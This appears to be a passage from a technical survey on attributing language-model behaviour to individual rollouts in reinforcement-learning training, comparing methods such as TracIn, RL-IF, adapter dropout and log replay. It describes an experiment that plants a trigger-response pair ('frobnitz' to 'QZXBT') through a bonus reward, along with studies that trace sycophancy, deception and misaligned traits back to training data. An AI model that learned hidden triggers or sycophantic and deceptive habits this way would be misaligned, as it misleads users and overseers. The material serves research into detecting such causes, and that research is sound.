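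Suppose one of the four responses in a GRPO group is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has $-0.58$. Removing the correct response can mean two things. If we remove only its gradient, the gradients from the three wrong responses still make those responses less likely. If we remove it before GRPO computes the advantages, the remaining rewards are all 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. For this reason, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) built the attribution method in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* on PPO rather than GRPO.

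### Two routes to the final policy

A rollout affects the final policy in two ways. Suppose a language model solves an algebra problem by substitution and receives a reward. The update changes the model's weights, and every later update starts from those changed weights. Liu and colleagues call this the optimisation effect. There is also a sampling effect, in which the changed model uses substitution in more of its responses in the next round, and the rewards for those responses may reinforce it further.

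Fixed-data removal leaves out the second route. Measuring both routes requires generating new responses, which can be the slowest part of training. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters writing up to 8,192 tokens per response, sampling one batch took 320 seconds and computing the gradients took 36 seconds.

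### Scoring records within one round

Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only how a record affected the round that used it. The data for that round already exist, so no sampling effect can arise. They adapt TracIn, a method from supervised learning, and score record $i$ as

$$I_i=\sum_{j}\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla \ell_i(\theta_j).$$

The sum runs over the updates that used the record, $\ell_i$ is the record's contribution to the PPO objective, and $f$ is the target, such as the stand-in for the return. Each product is the first-order change in the target from a small step on that record, so a positive score means the record helped.

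To save computation when filtering data, they evaluate the product only once, at the start of the round, and define the target with the round's own records. At that point $\rho=1$, and the gradient of the stand-in for the return is the average policy gradient of the batch. The score therefore measures how well a record's update agrees with the average update of its round. This works if the average update improves the policy. If most of the advantages were wrong, the few records with correct advantages would receive negative scores.

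In FrozenLake, a small grid with holes to avoid, many of the lowest-scoring records had advantages with the wrong sign, positive for steps away from the goal and negative for steps towards it. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the critic-based advantages with averages over sampled returns.

They also removed the records with negative scores, retrained from the start of the round, and compared the returns. Removing these records mostly improved the policy, while removing a similar number at random mostly made it worse. An exception was a round of a motorway-driving task in which ordinary PPO was losing performance. One would expect this from a score that relies on the average update.

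In the same task, Hu and colleagues tracked which records most influenced the decision to slow down behind another car as the agent learned this behaviour. At first, the top records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the traffic. Later, the top records came from similar situations. Once the policy had nearly converged, most scores were close to zero and noise determined much of the ranking.

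Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. Each score measures a record's effect only up to the end of the round, so it does not predict how the finished agent would differ without that record.

### Following a record across rounds

RL-IF, the method of Liu and colleagues, extends the calculation to later rounds. Removing one use of a record $z$ from a batch of size $b$ changes the weights by $\Delta=\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell$ is now a loss to reduce. At each update in a later round, the difference becomes

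$$\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{b}H\Big)\Delta\;-\;\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla\ell(x)\,\big[\nabla\log P(x)\cdot\Delta_0\big].$$

The first term is the optimisation effect, where $H$, the Hessian of the batch's summed loss, determines whether the update shrinks or amplifies the difference. The second term is the sampling effect. $\Delta_0$ is the difference in weights when the round's data were collected, and the bracket estimates how much more or less likely the changed policy would have been to produce record $x$. The sum counts $x$ more or less heavily to match, much like the reweighting of logged data that Rege describes. The score is the final difference multiplied by the gradient of the target, and one backward pass through the saved training run can score every record.

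Measuring a sample's influence over more rounds can reverse the result, as it did for the lunar-landing samples that looked harmful at first. In the two examples that Liu and colleagues show, the agent steadies its craft. One possible reason for the reversal is that firing an engine slightly lowers the reward at once, while a steady craft raises it only after the policy has learned to land. They also found that, in general, one-round scores tend to be too high for samples from late in an episode.

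The two individual examples are weaker evidence than the general pattern. Liu and colleagues estimated the influences by removing a sample and measuring the change, but they warn elsewhere that removing a single record changes the result far less than random variation between training runs does.

### Does the data-collection route matter?

To test the scores against real removals, Liu and colleagues trained simulated robots for two consecutive rounds of PPO. They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples, removed each one, and retrained 32 times with newly collected data in the later round. They then calculated the rank correlation between the summed scores of each subset and the average change in the validation loss. The table gives the means and standard errors over three seeds:

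| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $-0.031\pm0.058$ | $-0.063\pm0.032$ |
| Gradient products (TracIn) | $0.055\pm0.102$ | $0.138\pm0.037$ |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | $0.191\pm0.037$ | $0.218\pm0.027$ |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | $0.192\pm0.033$ | $0.218\pm0.026$ |

Including the sampling effect made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the version without it, which takes less compute, is usually good enough, and they use that version to filter data.

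In practice, the estimate of the sampling effect replaces $P(x)$ with the probability of the recorded action in the recorded state. This accounts for a changed policy choosing different actions, but not for those actions leading it to different states. The two equal correlations show that adding this partial estimate did not improve the scores, but they do not show that new data collection has little effect.

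Both correlations are also low. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranking, so the scores predict little of what happens after removal, even for large subsets. When Liu and colleagues held the later rollouts fixed and removed single records, their scores agreed well with retraining, and the agreement declined only slowly over five rounds. Agreement may be lower with fresh data because the new rollouts differ by chance, or because the estimator misses changes in the data. Retraining twice for each subset, once with the recorded rollouts and once with fresh ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

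FrozenLake gave a different result. Over two rounds with fresh data, the correlation with single-record removals was 0.69 when the estimate included the sampling effect and 0.46 when it did not, while plain gradient products reached 0.54. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the advantage of including the sampling effect is only suggestive. Liu and colleagues point out that FrozenLake used a learning rate 50 times that of the robot tasks, and that its loss surface was much less curved. This is consistent with Rege's bandit, where the gap between the two kinds of removal shrinks quickly as the step size falls.

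Two rounds are also far fewer than the 500 in the full Ant runs. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the relative size of the sampling effect that grows slowly with the number of rounds, but only if the learning rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the rounds elapsed. With a constant learning rate, the same argument gives a bound that grows exponentially. The sampling effect might still stay small over a long run, but neither the proof nor the two-round test establishes this.

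### A planted behaviour in a language model

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal tried to make Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". The model first trained on ten examples of the pair, then on 1,000 steps of GRPO. During the first 200 steps, half of the responses were eligible for a bonus reward of 8 if they contained "QZXBT", and the responses that received this bonus are the known cause of the behaviour.

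An earlier experiment with a similar setup supports that description. When Nautiyal removed the boosted responses and retrained, the rate of planted replies fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses did not change the rate.

Several attribution methods then ranked the training data by how closely each step's gradient matched the gradient for producing the planted word. If $n$ responses had received the bonus, Nautiyal measured what share of the top $n$ were among them:

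| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best targeted method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Ranking steps by gradient size, shown in the second row, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds, even though it uses no information about the planted word. In GRPO, if every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes no gradient. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so the steps with boosted responses tended to have large gradients. The targeted methods' apparent success therefore came mostly from finding the steps in which the model learned anything at all.

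Among early steps with a nonzero gradient, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. All the responses in a step shared one stored gradient, so even a perfect ranking of steps would have scored only about 0.11 above chance.

Nautiyal therefore computed separate gradients for individual responses. The training logs contained no text, so he sampled new responses from a checkpoint saved at step 100. This tests only whether gradients can distinguish responses that contain the planted word, which is easier than finding the training responses that taught it. At that checkpoint, 82 to 93% of responses contained the word, and those without it were unusual for the model. Ranking responses by the probability the model gave their text worked at least as well as any gradient method.

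After a correction for this, ranking by gradient direction placed a response with the planted word above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time on the three seeds, where 50% is chance. Ranking by gradient size did so 73%, 52% and 74% of the time. With a new sample of responses from the second model, its result for direction fell from 62% to 53%. A researcher who tested one model on one sample could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which model and sample they used.

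On all three seeds, the gradient of the planted word's own tokens had a positive cosine similarity (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30) with a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses. The similarity was near or below zero when the target was built by putting the word at the start of a reply. Scoring short spans of text may therefore work better than scoring whole responses, in which a few important tokens contribute little to the total gradient.

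The experiment covers one small model and a behaviour that a text search would find immediately. It did not test RL-IF, and it included a one-round method only as a baseline, applied to late responses, none of which were boosted. It still shows that a comparison with chance is too easy a test for GRPO, and that gradient size should be a standard control.

### Filtering rollouts to improve training

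Much of the evidence for attribution in on-policy training comes from filtering, in which researchers score the data, drop the worst, and see whether the model learns faster. This is a useful test of a training technique but a lenient test of attribution. Suppose 500 of 1,000 rollouts help by one unit each and the other 500 harm by one unit each. If a filter drops 300 harmful rollouts and 200 helpful ones, the total effect of the data rises from 0 to +100. Training improves even though 40% of the dropped rollouts were helpful.

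Hu and colleagues' filter matched ordinary PPO in 20 to 67% fewer rounds across their control tasks, and random filtering did worse than no filtering. The comparison with random filtering shows that the scores help identify which records to drop, but not that each record had the effect its score indicates. Filtering records by their agreement with the average update could be enough to produce the gain.

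Liu and colleagues' filter trains the agent for up to five rounds, scores all the records, then returns to the starting policy and trains again without the worst ones. On average, it needed 42.8% fewer rollouts than PPO to reach the same performance. In Ant, the peak return rose from 734 to 1,643, though with a standard error of 409. Total computing time fell in four of the six tasks but rose slightly in Ant and by 16% in FrozenLake. Because the second pass learns from data that later policies collected, some of the benefit may come from rewinding to the starting policy. A fair control would also rewind but drop random records, and Liu and colleagues do not say whether their random baseline does this.

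Both groups also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. Hu and colleagues cut total running time to about a quarter by dropping roughly half the responses. Liu and colleagues report that their method reduced test toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as the one-round filter. Both groups used a classifier built for Danish to measure test toxicity on continuations of English Wikipedia comments, so the exact speed-ups may be unreliable. Toxicity during training, which Liu and colleagues scored with a different classifier, also fell faster with their filter.

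Shu and colleagues apply filtering to reasoning with a method called I-PPO. It scores each response by multiplying the response's gradient by the gradient of a supervised loss on human-written solutions. It then drops responses with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, I-PPO improved significantly on the baselines in 36 of 45 settings. For example, Llama 3 8B's share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56% with PPO to 68% with I-PPO. Dropping half of the responses at random did worse.

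Shu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for three kinds of flawed reasoning in responses that reached the right answer. In mathematics, 23 to 30% of those with negative scores skipped essential steps, compared with 11 to 19% of those with positive scores, so the scores are somewhat related to the quality of reasoning. But roughly 60 to 75% of the correct responses that I-PPO dropped showed none of the three flaws.

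Those responses may have scored badly because they differed in style from the human-written solutions. The filter also gives I-PPO information that PPO lacks, since the human solutions guide every round. Training the PPO baseline directly on the same solutions would show how much of the gain comes from them, but the ablations do not include this comparison. Shu and colleagues also do not remove individual responses and retrain to check the scores.

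Zhu and colleagues score prompts instead of responses. Before training, they sample several responses to every prompt from the starting model. At each later stage, they reweight these stored responses by how likely the current model is to produce them, then use them to estimate the current model's gradient for each prompt. They train on the 10% of prompts whose gradients best match those of a validation set. Reusing the stored responses avoids sampling new ones to score the prompts, but it depends on the current model staying close to the starting model.

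With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this averaged 69.5% on the target benchmarks after 500 steps, about the same as training on all the prompts for 1,000 steps. The same prompt can be used in many rounds with different responses, so its score can guide future training even after the old responses are gone. But the score cannot show which responses taught the model a particular behaviour.

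## Which techniques carry over to language-model training

Techniques for replay buffers mostly assume that an agent trains on its stored experience many times. Language-model training usually discards the model's responses after brief use, although this has begun to change. Few researchers have tried these techniques on language models, so most of the conclusions in this section are inferences from how each technique works.

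### How far training now reuses rollouts

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that current methods mainly use on-policy data. It suggests that off-policy value estimation is difficult because there are many possible actions, rewards are sparse and responses are long.

In asynchronous training, the model may change between generating a response and training on it. Generating responses can take around 80% of training time, according to *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026), and a conventional system waits for the slowest response in each batch. An asynchronous system generates on some processors while it trains on others. *RollArt* (2025) describes a week-long production run of this kind on 3,000 graphics processors. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training agents in up to 32,000 environments, with each trajectory joining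 the training queue as soon as it finishes, whichever version of the model produced it.

Systems usually limit the lag. *DORA* (2026) limits the number of versions between the policy that generated a response and the policy being trained on it. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes using both approaches, with entirely on-policy training for reasoning and asynchronous training for agent tasks. In the asynchronous stage, several successive versions of the model could each generate part of one response, and the system discarded the response if the oldest of those versions was too far out of date.

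Trainers usually use each rollout only once, even when it is stale. Tian and colleagues note this about existing systems and add a replay buffer to reuse recent rollouts. They report up to 2.06 times the training throughput of other systems, with comparable or better model performance. However, simply reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's samples slowed learning and made the final model worse. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* also finds that a well-designed buffer can greatly reduce the computation needed for generation, but describes replay as largely unexplored in this setting.

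*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains on every fresh rollout with a nonzero advantage, adds half as many from a buffer, and deletes any rollout more than ten steps old. It uses each rollout only about 1.5 times on average, whereas the simulated robots of Hiraoka and colleagues replayed each transition about a thousand times. With a model of 4 billion parameters, replay raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.8% to 29.4%, though the standard deviation across seeds was 2.25 points. Two simpler replay schemes, which drew fresh and old rollouts from a single pool, did worse than no replay.

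Language-model training is no longer always on-policy, but its conditions are still very different from those most replay-buffer methods were designed for. A technique that needs hundreds of updates per experience to detect an effect will probably not work on single rollouts.

### What it means to remove a rollout from a GRPO group

GRPO adds a complication that replay buffers do not have. Because advantages are relative to the group, removing or editing one response changes the updates from the others. The table shows what happens to a group with one correct response and three wrong ones, listing the correct response first where it remains:

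| Change | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, -0.58, -0.58, -0.58 |
| Remove the success | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Remove one failure | 1, 0, 0 | 1.41, -0.71, -0.71 |
| Lower one failure's reward to -1 | 1, -1, 0, 0 | 1.41, -1.41, 0, 0 |
| Give one failure a bonus of 8 | 1, 8, 0, 0 | -0.37, 1.72, -0.67, -0.67 |
| Raise the success's reward to 100 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, -0.58, -0.58, -0.58 |

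The bonus for one failure makes the correct response's advantage negative, so training makes that response less likely although its own reward is unchanged. Raising the correct response's reward to 100 doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the driving experiments of *D'BEAST*, by contrast, removing a penalty had a direct effect only on the edited record's update, and it affected other updates only through later bootstrapping.

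Removing one failure lowers the success's advantage, but GRPO also averages over the group, so the success's weight in the average rises slightly, from $1.73/4=0.43$ to $1.41/3=0.47$.

These side effects depend on the size of the group. If $k$ of $G$ responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. *GLM-5* reports groups of 32 for reasoning. With one success in such a group, removing a failure only lowers the success's advantage from 5.57 to 5.48. Removing the success would still reduce every other advantage to zero.

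A training system may also have its own rule for replacing a removed response. The system described in *GLM-5* excludes a response when the agent's software environment crashes. If more than half of the group is still valid, it repeats valid responses to fill the group; otherwise it drops the group. Suppose it applied this rule before computing advantages in the group of four. If one failure were removed, repeating another failure would restore the original advantages, while repeating the success would give advantages of 1, 1, -1 and -1. An attribution study therefore has to specify what happens to the rest of the group when it removes a response.

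Replay preserves these connections for longer. Yoo and colleagues store each rollout's original advantage, and refreshing it would require generating the whole group again. They also discard groups whose rewards are all equal, so without the success, none of the three failures would have entered the buffer.

However, a group whose advantages are all zero can still change the model in some systems. *EchoRL* (2026), for example, adds a supervised loss on part of a successful response, so the model can learn from a group of equally successful responses.

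Gradient scores such as RL-IF treat the advantages of other records as fixed. If they were applied unchanged to GRPO, they would capture a response's own update but miss its effect on the rest of the group. One could differentiate the advantages too, but a first-order estimate would be poor for a rare success. In a group with three failures and one success of weight $w$, each failure's advantage is $-\sqrt{w/3}$. Extrapolating from the slope at $w=1$ predicts that removing the success would change this advantage from -0.58 to -0.29, but the correct value is zero.

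### Closed-form removal

The importance-sampling formulas of Gottesman and colleagues apply to logged responses with little change. They require each response's reward and its probability under both the policy that generated it and the policy being evaluated. Some training systems already store the necessary data. For example, the replay buffer in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records whole episodes with their rewards and original log-probabilities.

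The difficulty is that the weights can be very large or very small. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences multiply. If a new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the response has a weight of about 21,000, and if it makes each 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A few responses could then dominate the estimate. The removal formula would correctly identify them as influential, but their influence would mostly be a sign that the log contains too little information about the new policy. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a related problem in training, where weights for whole responses can become large when the rollouts are stale.

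Even an exact answer would show only how much an evaluation of the policy depends on one logged response, whether or not the policy trained on it. The formula could help check an offline evaluation before deployment, but it cannot identify the rollout that led a model to flatter its users.

The formulas for fitted Q-evaluation are harder to apply to language-model training because GRPO has no Q-function. PPO does have a critic, and Shu and colleagues describe theirs as a copy of the language model that outputs a single number. Applying the linear formula to that output layer would explain part of the critic's predictions, but not how the policy learned from them. There appears to be no published test of either formula on a language model.

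### Influence functions and gradient tracing

On-policy training lacks the fixed loss that the classical influence function needs, because each round optimises a new objective built from that round's responses.

Evaluating old rollouts at the final weights can also give an inverse-Hessian score of zero to an early response that was among the most important in the run. This happens when the response was well rewarded and the final model has moved past the clipping limit for every token in it, because the response's objective then has no gradient at the final weights.

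RL-IF suits this setting better because it traces a change along the path of training and so does not require an optimum. Liu and colleagues applied it to GPT-Neo using an approximation of the Hessian that takes less compute, but only as a filter over short windows. Their derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language-model training often uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales updates using past gradients. Removing a rollout would therefore also change the size of later steps, which the formula omits.

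Asynchronous training would make the tracing harder. To account for how a changed policy affects later data, the calculation would have to use the policy version that generated each response, or several versions for a long response. *GLM-5* describes keeping a long history of checkpoints as infeasible and instead uses the probabilities recorded during generation. Those probabilities are enough to compute importance ratios, but tracing also needs gradients at the old weights.

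### Turn-over dropout on adapters

Turn-over dropout needs masks from the start of training, so it could work only on a new model. A practical design would freeze the pretrained weights, train adapters, and use each group of rollouts to update only half of them. Kobayashi and colleagues used adapters successfully in supervised learning, but nobody appears to have tried this with reinforcement learning on a language model.

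Both halves would share the frozen base, but this wouldn't carry any rollout's influence from one half to the other, because no rollout trains the base. If the pretrained model was already sycophantic, both halves would probably be sycophantic too, and the rollouts would score near zero. Those scores would be correct for the reinforcement-learning stage, but they wouldn't identify the cause in the pretraining data.

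On-policy training would also require generating each response with the same mask that is later used to train on it. If the model generated a response with all the adapters but only half of them were trained on it, the response would be off-policy from the first update. Its importance ratio would not start at 1, and clipping might remove some tokens before those adapters had been trained on them. In GRPO, all the responses to a prompt would need the same mask, since their advantages depend on one another.

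A single response would probably have too small an effect to measure, so the unit would have to be larger, such as all the responses to one category of prompts over many rounds. A category could receive thousands of updates, and its score would suggest which kind of task led to a behaviour. Scoring would still require generating new text, and testing 300 flipped masks on 100 prompts would take 30,000 responses. Leaks between masks would affect those results as they do for robots.

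### Retraining without groups of rollouts

Retraining requires the fewest assumptions about how the model learns, and it worked on a small language model in Nautiyal's earlier experiment with a planted word.

Deshmukh and colleagues could cluster an offline agent's finished dataset and delete one cluster at a time, but on-policy rollouts do not exist until training produces them. Removal with re-collection therefore needs a rule that covers responses not yet generated, such as "exclude every response that claims to have run a test". Removing whole categories of prompts is simpler and leaves the remaining GRPO groups intact.

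The main obstacle is computation. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, 80 of them spent generating responses. Retraining ten times, leaving out a different category each time, would take about 1,000 hours if the model generated new responses in every run. Reusing the old responses would reduce this to about 200 hours, but would instead estimate the effect of removing a category from a fixed dataset.

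Variation between runs also increases the amount of retraining needed. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three models trained with identical settings but different seeds gave the planted reply to 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. If a single retraining lowered the rate by 30 points, the drop could therefore be due to chance, so a researcher would need to retrain with several seeds for each category.

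### Replaying a training log

Replaying a log avoids generating responses again, but the log must contain the exact tokens, rewards, original probabilities and batches. For asynchronous training, it must also contain the order in which responses arrived and the model versions that generated them. The system in *GLM-5* records each trajectory's exact tokens because converting tokens to text and back can change them.

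A replay is informative only while the altered model could plausibly have written the logged responses. Suppose a researcher removes the boosted responses that taught Nautiyal's model the word "QZXBT" and replays everything else. The altered model might hardly ever write the word, but the later part of the log would be full of responses containing it. Training on any with positive advantages would teach the model the word again. The boosted responses could then look unimportant, even though those later responses exist only because of them.

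Experiments with stale rollouts give a rough idea of how much mismatch training can tolerate. *GAC* (2026) uses a staleness level to set how far generation lags behind training. At level 16, two methods meant for off-policy data ended 4 to 5 points below on-policy accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary GRPO collapsed at level 32. *GAC*'s proposed method stayed within 0.1 points of on-policy training at level 16, so the tolerable mismatch depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

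These levels do not directly give a safe replay length, because the altered model in a replay differs from the original due to a removal, not a delay. A researcher could instead compare the probabilities that the two models give to the logged tokens, and stop the replay when those probabilities diverge. Liu and colleagues keep the replays in their filter short for a similar reason, warning that long ones create a severe mismatch.

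Replay suits language models better than it suits robots in one respect. Single-turn training on a fixed list of prompts meets Rege's condition for recovering the effect of new data collection by reweighting logged data, because the model's only choices are its tokens and their probabilities can be computed. But the weights would multiply over the tokens of each response and over all the responses in earlier rounds, so the method would probably work only for very small changes over a few rounds.

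### From returns to deception and sycophancy

Most attribution scores for agents concern the return or a Q-value, but a developer may want to know which rollouts made a model deceptive or sycophantic. For policy-gradient methods, changing the target is mathematically simple. Let $d(x,y)$ be a score for how sycophantic response $y$ to prompt $x$ is, and let $b$ be the average score. The target becomes

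$$f(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[(d(x,y)-b)\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

where the average is over test prompts and responses sampled from the model under study. At that model's weights, the gradient of $f$ is the gradient of the expected sycophancy score. This is the stand-in for the return with a different reward. Turn-over dropout and retraining don't even need a gradient, only a way to measure the behaviour.

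A Q-function is harder to retarget because it predicts the reward used in training. If that reward favors pleasing the user, an answer that pleases the user can have a high Q-value whether it is accurate or false. A researcher would have to train a separate critic to predict the sycophancy score.

The harder problem is defining $d$. A model that agrees with a false statement may be sycophantic or may lack the relevant knowledge. To separate the two, one could ask each question with and without the user's mistaken opinion and score the difference in how often the model endorses the mistake. If it does so 40% of the time with the opinion and 10% without it, the score is 30 percentage points. Similarly, a test for deception should first establish that the model answers correctly when it has no incentive to answer falsely, then measure how often it answers falsely when it has one.

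Such a measure would also need many samples. When the rate is around 40%, estimating the difference between two models with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 19,000 responses from each. One rollout probably has a much smaller effect than half a point, so only groups of rollouts could be tested directly.

Another approach uses the model's internal activity as the target. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start with a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer that represents a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. They then replace the usual target with

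$$f_v(x)=v^\top a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the layer's activations on input $x$. Influence functions estimate how each training example changes this value. The aim is to find examples that share a trait, since conventional scores often pick out examples that merely share words with the test prompt.

Kowal and colleagues tested this in supervised fine-tuning on four datasets. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half contained material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially lowered the trait score in every setting. A much simpler method, which multiplies an example's activations by $v$, was about 20 times faster and often competitive. But it can give high scores to text the model would have written anyway and would learn little from.

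These datasets had a concentrated cause, and a trait in ordinary training may not. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested several attribution methods on both kinds of problem. In a mixture of 6,000 risky financial answers and 6,000 benign conversations, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They removed half the data in different ways and retrained:

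| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.9% |
| Highest by influence function | 12.2% |
| Highest by a probe of the model's activations | 2.7% |
| Highest by a language-model judge | 0% |

They then tried to remove broader habits that a model had picked up from 25,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Except for the habit of refusing harmful requests, removing the 10% of examples with the highest scores generally worked no better than removing a random 10%. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words such as "feeling", yet filtering did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often.

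Training on coding problems alone also produced many of these habits. Rosser and Lee suggest that the pretrained model already had a general assistant character and that almost any fine-tuning brought it out. If so, no small set of examples produced the habits, and even a perfect attribution method would not find one. Their experiment used a shortened form of fine-tuning, and the resulting models often failed to act as usable assistants, so the finding may not hold for full training.

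Results for preference training are similarly mixed. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a model's new willingness to comply with certain harmful requests to particular preference data, and removing those data significantly reduced that willingness. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that sycophancy can pass from one model to another through diffuse signals in the data.

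None of these tests used on-policy reinforcement learning. In the toxicity experiments by Hu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, the target was closely related to the training reward. No published test appears to trace sycophancy or deception to rollouts when the behavior arose as a side effect of some other reward. Such a test should also check that the retrained model is still competent, because a model that barely answers questions would score low on sycophancy. Rosser and Lee found that models with lower scores for a habit were often worse assistants too.

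If a disposition is learned from thousands of rollouts, changing part of the reward may be more informative than ranking individual responses. *GLM-5* describes a general training stage that combines fixed rules with scores from two kinds of reward model. A researcher who suspected that one of those scores rewarded flattery could remove it from the reward for every response, recompute the advantages, and retrain with new rollouts. Comparing sycophancy with and without that score, over several seeds, would measure its effect without identifying the individual responses responsible.
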